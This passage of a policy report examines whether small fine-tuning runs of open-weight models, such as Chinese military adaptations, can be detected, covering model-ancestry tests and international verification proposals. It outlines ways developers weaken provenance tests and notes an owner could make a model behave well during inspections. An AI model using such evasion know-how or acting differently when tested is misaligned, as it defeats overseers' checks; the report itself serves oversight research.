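Their description does not mention fine-tuning, but the two models together need only about 204 GB in 16-bit form, which would fit on three H100s. Sixteen H100s would be enough to fully fine-tune the larger model. The laboratory may have planned to do that, or it may have wanted the extra chips for faster answers or other calculations. The notice also does not show that the chips arrived.

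IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises notices cited by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In one, from October 2024, the military asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, with the option of adapting them there to its own needs. This notice refers to adaptation more clearly, but still only as a plan. Another, from May 2026, required four families of Chinese models to work on an internal network without internet access. If the military adapted a model there with its own staff and machines, no cloud company or hosted service would have a record of it.

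Most such notices concern using a model rather than training one. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA documents in six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One of the biggest contractors builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips, which do not appear in American export records. American chips can also be hard to trace. Nvidia told Reuters that it cannot track individual resales of its products (Taipei Times, 2025).

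Companies sometimes disclose adaptations when officials ask. Airbnb told House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Nothing suggests that this broke a rule, but the investigators learned of it only by writing to the company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warn in their report that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

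### No compute signals

The table compares four projects from papers with two plans from procurement notices.

| Case | Base model | Training data | Hardware | What revealed it | Compute signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama 13B, first or second version | 100,000 military dialogue records | Unknown | Academic paper | No |
| NORINCO combat simulation | Llama 2 70B | Apparently feedback from simulated exercises | Unknown | Conference paper | No |
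| Unit 96941 code summaries | A Chinese model, not named in the reports | Summaries written by GPT-3.5 | Unknown | Academic paper | No |
| North University of China text classifier | Not named in the reports | Text written by Claude 3 Haiku | Unknown | Academic paper | No |
| Military office network (planned) | Zhipu GLM | Unknown | Unknown | Procurement notice | No |
| PLA laboratory (fine-tuning not confirmed) | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Unknown | 16 H100s requested | Procurement notice | No, only a request for chips |

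The laboratory's notice comes closest to a compute signal because it names the chips, but it contains no evidence that they were ever switched on. There is no public sign that anyone was measuring the power draw of the machines in these cases or reading their counters, so the cases do not prove that compute monitoring would have failed.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases became public because the people involved did not hide them. The ChatBIT team published the name of its base model and the size of its dataset. A project that stayed secret would not appear in this kind of search, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. Eighty published projects, for example, could be 80% of 100 projects or 1% of 8,000.

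Cheung believes the papers are probably "just the tip of the iceberg", since admitting to copying American models would undermine China's claims of technological self-reliance. Some of the papers deal with concealment, including one on removing the hidden marks that can show where a model came from. Undisclosed projects are therefore likely, but their number can't be determined from this evidence.

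The papers also describe work that is often old by the time people read about it. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so recent papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported on the Unit 96941 paper about a year after it appeared.

The list also reflects where people looked. Reuters, the Jamestown Foundation and CSET were studying the Chinese military, so they found Chinese military projects. The South Korean military model and FitzGerald and colleagues' military model also became known through their developers' papers. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model has no reason to write a paper and does not publish requests for proposals, so the same search would probably miss it.

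### Comparing weights

Ancestry tests check whether a developer made one model from another, without relying on the developer's honesty. They work because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. Such tests could fill a large gap in public records. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed.

Their tool compares a suspect model's weights with those of possible parents. One of its four measures is cosine similarity. If x and y are matching lists of weights from the two models, then:

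cosine similarity = Σxy / (√Σx² × √Σy²)

The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The other measures compare how widely the weights vary in each layer, some smaller lists of parameters, and the strengths of the components in each matrix.

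The tool samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, but the tester needs access to the weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were documented by the organisations that released them. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, though. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have a one-in-20 chance of making no errors in 107 independent comparisons. At that rate, comparing one base model with the three million models on Hugging Face could produce more than 80,000 false matches.

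A comparison of weights has led to one public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the weights vary from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, whereas for unrelated models it is typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it.

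### Comparing answers

A tester who cannot obtain the weights can compare the models' answers instead. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils make the same unusual errors. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester gives the base model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options for each in four different orders.
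2. The tester keeps the questions on which the base model usually picks the same wrong option but an unrelated model usually does not.
3. From these, the tester selects the 40 that best combine a strong preference in the base model with a mistake that the unrelated model rarely makes.
4. The tester puts the 40 questions to the suspect model in all four orders and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

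On one set of 40 questions, the answers of a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched those of the original model on 39. Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, matched Qwen-2.5-7B on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method correctly identified 86 of the related pairs (87.8%) and produced about six false matches. It also worked when the suspect model had extra instructions or access to a document search.

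The tester needs the base model's internal scores for each answer option but only ordinary text answers from the suspect model, so an investigator could test a chatbot through its public website. The check itself took 38 seconds.

An earlier method, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), compares which token each model produces next. It found only 19.4% of related pairs in the same test. Part of the difference came from prompt formatting. When every model received plain text without chat formatting, the best older method found 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma found 89.8%.

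Another way to identify a fine-tuned model's base model uses the order of the base model's training data. Models tend to memorise text seen late in training better than text seen earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 fine-tuned models still showed this pattern for their base models' data. In all but six cases, the result would have had a probability of at most about one in 100 million if the models were unrelated. The tester needs a record of the training order, which many developers do not publish.

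### Changes that weaken the tests

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's parent. In *SELF* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B until it worked much worse, and its weights still matched the original. Changes to a model's structure hide the parent better. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that some weight-based tests failed after heavy pruning, which removes parts of a model, although its own test still worked.

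A developer can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats some weight-based measures but not an answer-based test. Retraining the model to answer differently could weaken the answer-based test. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against developers trying to evade it.

Weight-based tests cannot detect distillation because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. Stemma's test set included distilled models, but the test was whether it could identify the base model that each developer had trained, not the teacher. Either method might identify the Chinese base of Unit 96941's model, but neither has been shown to detect GPT-3.5's contribution.

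Asking a model who made it is less reliable. Cheung describes an experiment in which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to say it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say OpenAI had created it. The models could have learned these answers through deliberate distillation or from chatbot conversations that people had posted online.

### What a match can establish

A match is evidence that two models are related, but it does not always show that somebody trained one of them further. modelDNA correctly traced one lightly fine-tuned model to Llama 2 but labelled it a compressed copy, because training had barely changed its weights. An investigator may also need to compare the models' behaviour to establish that further training took place.

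A match also doesn't show who trained the model, on which chips or for what purpose. An ancestry test would probably link both the farming model and the South Korean military model to Qwen, so an investigator would have to question the models about crops and military doctrine to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the only basis for an accusation.

An ancestry test might show which version of Llama the ChatBIT team used, but someone outside the project would first have to obtain the model or find a way to query it, and by then the training would be long finished.

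## What verification proposals do about small runs

Ancestry tests examine finished models, but several teams have designed systems that would let countries check one another's AI development while it is under way. No government has adopted these designs, so the evidence for them comes from calculations, arms control precedents and expert judgement. The designers were focused on very large projects and mostly left small runs out on purpose.

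### The strictest draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, published in November 2025 and have since amended. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The draft contains four limits that bear on adaptation runs:

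- a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- a ban on post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement
- monitoring of all runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP
- registration of chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory

Before a monitored run, the developer would have to give the technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission.

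The first two rows of this table show how many times larger each run would have to be to reach the limit. The other rows show the hardware each run uses.

| Limit | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 31,000 times | 240 times | 78 times |
| Post-training ban, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 310,000 times | 2,400 times | 780 times |
| Cluster speed, 16 H100-equivalents | 0.17 | 16 | 8 |
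| Accelerator memory, 1,280 GB | 24 GB | 1,280 GB | About 1,130 GB |

Run B is exactly at both cluster limits, but only clusters above them need registration. Much bigger jobs would also stay under the monitoring limit. Under the 6ND rule, a developer could fully fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens before reaching 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. With an adapter, the developer could use 36 billion tokens.

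The agreement would cover some larger adaptation runs. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, at an estimated 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, would have needed approval, and its 512 chips would have needed registration. Fully fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way takes 10.7 TB of memory, more than eight times the limit. But the limit applies only to accelerator memory, so the KTransformers machine that trained adapters for the same model would not need registration.

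A cloud company would probably have to register the building where a customer carried out run B, since three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to exceed the limit. Inspectors there would monitor how the operator used the chips. They might notice run B, but the agreement would give them no reason to stop it.

### Why the limits are not lower

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the monitoring threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. They also note that models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. This reason is weaker for adaptation runs, which start from a model that may already have taken hundreds of times more compute to train.

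By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and many of these had open weights. Scher and colleagues concluded that countries could not prevent people from using the weights already released, but could prevent large modifications to them.

Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, the cluster would reach the post-training ban's threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days, and nobody would have to register it. They call it somewhat impractical to break the rules on so few chips, but they are referring to the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit, which would take two years to reach.

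The cluster limit reflects what inspectors could realistically find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. They rated how useful 11 search methods, including satellite images, sales records and informants, would be for clusters of different sizes. By their ratings, satellites and power monitoring stop being useful at sizes well above 16 chips, while mandatory reporting and watching the black market are still very useful at 16. They rated none of the 11 methods as even somewhat useful for finding a single H100.

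The limit is 16 H100s partly because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals owned them. The technical body could later lower the limit, perhaps to eight. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added the memory limit because a developer could otherwise split a large run among many small clusters, which strains the same limits.

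Technical progress could make all these numbers outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run the size of run B could achieve what takes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research into more efficient training, including methods that make better use of fine-tuning.

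### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Their scheme is for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but they also considered whether it could cover small-scale use of a powerful model. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to runs A, B and C.

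| Layer | How it works | Prospects for small runs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Might work on secure, enrolled chips |
| Network taps | A separate device samples the data passing between chips | Might work for run B, but run A uses only one chip |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power and other measurements with the declared work | Poor, because the run can fall within the margin of error |
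| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Poor if very few people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Poor for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Poor unless an agency is already watching the developer |

Signed records from the chip have the best chance of revealing a run's purpose. An inspector could use them to check which data a model was trained on, perhaps through software that reports only whether the data broke a rule. This could distinguish the farming project from the military one. But the chips would have to be much more secure than today's. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and a developer could still use an unenrolled gaming card.

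Baker and colleagues also suggest encrypting a powerful model so that only approved chips can run it. This could keep a closed model under control, but not an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B, whose unencrypted weights are already public.

A network tap has less to record as a run gets smaller. Run B's two servers exchange a lot of data, so a tap on the cable between them could help. Run C uses one server, so the tap would have to sit between the chips inside it. The most thorough taps require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chip, and even those would record no traffic between chips in run A.

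Inspectors would use sensors to confirm that declared work accounts for nearly all of a data centre's computing. A site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 GPU-hours available each day, and run B uses about 30. To rule out one such run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.98% of the day's capacity.

The scheme could also miss part of a large model's training. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors might verify that 90% of a frontier model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily all of it, because a small run could supply the rest. A developer could therefore pass an inspection of the main training run and adapt the model afterwards.

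### Why whistleblowers might help

Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programmes and interviews because they are relatively cheap, have many precedents and need no new hardware. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A developer hiding a violation in a project that size would need many people to keep quiet or tell the same story.

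Employees can help even if they do not know that a violation has occurred. An inspector could show an engineer the company's account of a project and ask whether it matched the engineer's own work. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest having many employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. If every visit lasted the same time, the employer could not tell who had reported something.

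*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. But neither work argues that they would reliably expose small runs. Baker and colleagues expect that they would not reliably expose small-scale use of a powerful model, because so few people need to be involved. One person could do run A at home, and if the developer had no duty to declare the run, there would be no declaration for an employee to contradict.

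### Barriers built for large runs

Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and say that agreements may later need to cover post-training. One of the methods they find most promising limits the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

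This limit would not affect any of the three reference runs. A group of 128 H100s could do eight copies of run B at once without sending any gradients outside the group. To interfere with run B, the limit would have to apply between individual chips, which would also disrupt ordinary use of models too large for one chip.

Scher and Thiergart's standard for a good barrier also works better against large projects than small ones. They suggest aiming to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, so a three-month run would take 25 years. Run B would take about a week and cost around $9,000, which many organisations could still afford.

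### What inspectors could check instead

Inspectors could examine the resources used for a small run, or the finished model, instead of looking for the run itself. Concentrations of chips are the easiest of these to count. To count them, inspectors would need sales records, a register of clusters and the right to enter buildings. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

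The United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block a search of its own territory. Counting chips would also miss small stocks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Split into groups of 16, these would make 6,250 to 62,500 clusters, each within the limit. Even an accurate count would show only how much training an organisation could do.

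Inspectors could learn what a project is for by comparing its budgets, emails, test reports and training logs with what employees say. They would need legal powers to demand documents. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

This approach is more promising than the small number of people needed for a run suggests, because an organisation usually also has to commission the model, collect the data, test the result and teach people to use it. Six researchers wrote the ChatBIT paper, for example, and the Korean military team had five practitioners check its benchmark. Some of the people involved may know a project's purpose but not when or where the training took place.

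The main objection is that inspectors have to know whom to question. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring everyone able to adapt a model would be neither practical nor acceptable. A small group could also delete its records, or choose members who would never report one another.

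A rule might also forbid training on certain weapons data or biological sequences, and inspectors could check who had received copies. They would need either the training files or access logs from the organisations that hold the data. To check for distillation, they could use the logs of the company running the stronger model.

Files are much harder to control than chips. The 1,000 worked solutions in the s1 project would take up about 20 MB, assuming an average of 5,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token. The Korean team built much of its dataset from public documents, so inspectors would have learned little from access logs. Controls are more likely to work for data that only a few organisations hold, such as classified recordings from military sensors. Even then, inspectors would have to read sensitive material or trust software to examine it.

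Inspectors could also test models that an organisation has already put to use. They could ask a model questions, measure its ability to do something forbidden or run an ancestry test. An ordinary account might be enough to test a public chatbot, but testing a model inside a military network would require the owner's cooperation, a captured device or an informant with a copy.

Baker and colleagues identify several weaknesses in testing public products. The tests would miss systems that are not public, such as one used for cyberattacks. A dishonest owner might recognise the tests and make the model behave well during them. Good behaviour also does not show how the developer trained the model.

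The owner could also change the model after the test. An adapter may be only a few megabytes, so switching adapters can be quick. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the tested model has the same code and weights as the one in use, with secure hardware keeping both sides' information private. They caution that current chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments, and that researchers still cannot reliably measure many important properties of AI systems.

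### The disagreement over small runs

One response to these gaps is to lower the limits. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body's director do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. With a lower limit, more runs would have to be declared. Failing to declare one would itself be a violation, which could help investigators who found evidence later.

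But a modest reduction in the cluster limit, for example to eight H100s and 640 GB, would not be enough. The hardware for runs B and C would need registration, but the card for run A would not. Run B could also avoid registration by using offloading to fit on a single eight-chip H100 server. Covering run B wherever it took place would require lowering the monitoring limit about 240-fold, and two governments would then have to send inspectors to approve a two-hour job.

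Baker and colleagues are more willing to let small runs go undetected. They say that monitoring only large projects could be seen as an advantage because it limits government overreach, though they acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even on a small scale. They expect improvements in chips and training methods to make it impossible to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely. Monitoring the most advanced projects would still give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

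Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will always be ready in time, and give biological weapons as a case where attacking may stay much cheaper than defending. They still leave small runs unmonitored because they think training on 16 H100s for a realistic length of time probably poses little risk. But their argument is about preventing superintelligence, and a small run could cause serious harm without bringing anyone closer to that.

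Governments could also set obligations on conduct and finished systems that apply regardless of how much compute a developer used. Scher and colleagues include such obligations in the early stages of a possible path to their proposed agreement. The United States and China would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, health services or elections. They would later exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose and abilities of their most consequential AI systems.

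Such rules address the harm directly, but they are hard to write and often hard to enforce in time. Baker and colleagues say that turning policy aims into precise technical rules is an unsolved problem. A country might learn only after a cyberattack that another had broken its promise, and it would then have to establish who was responsible. The yearly reports would exclude model weights, so the other country could not use the reports to compare a system's weights with those of a known model.
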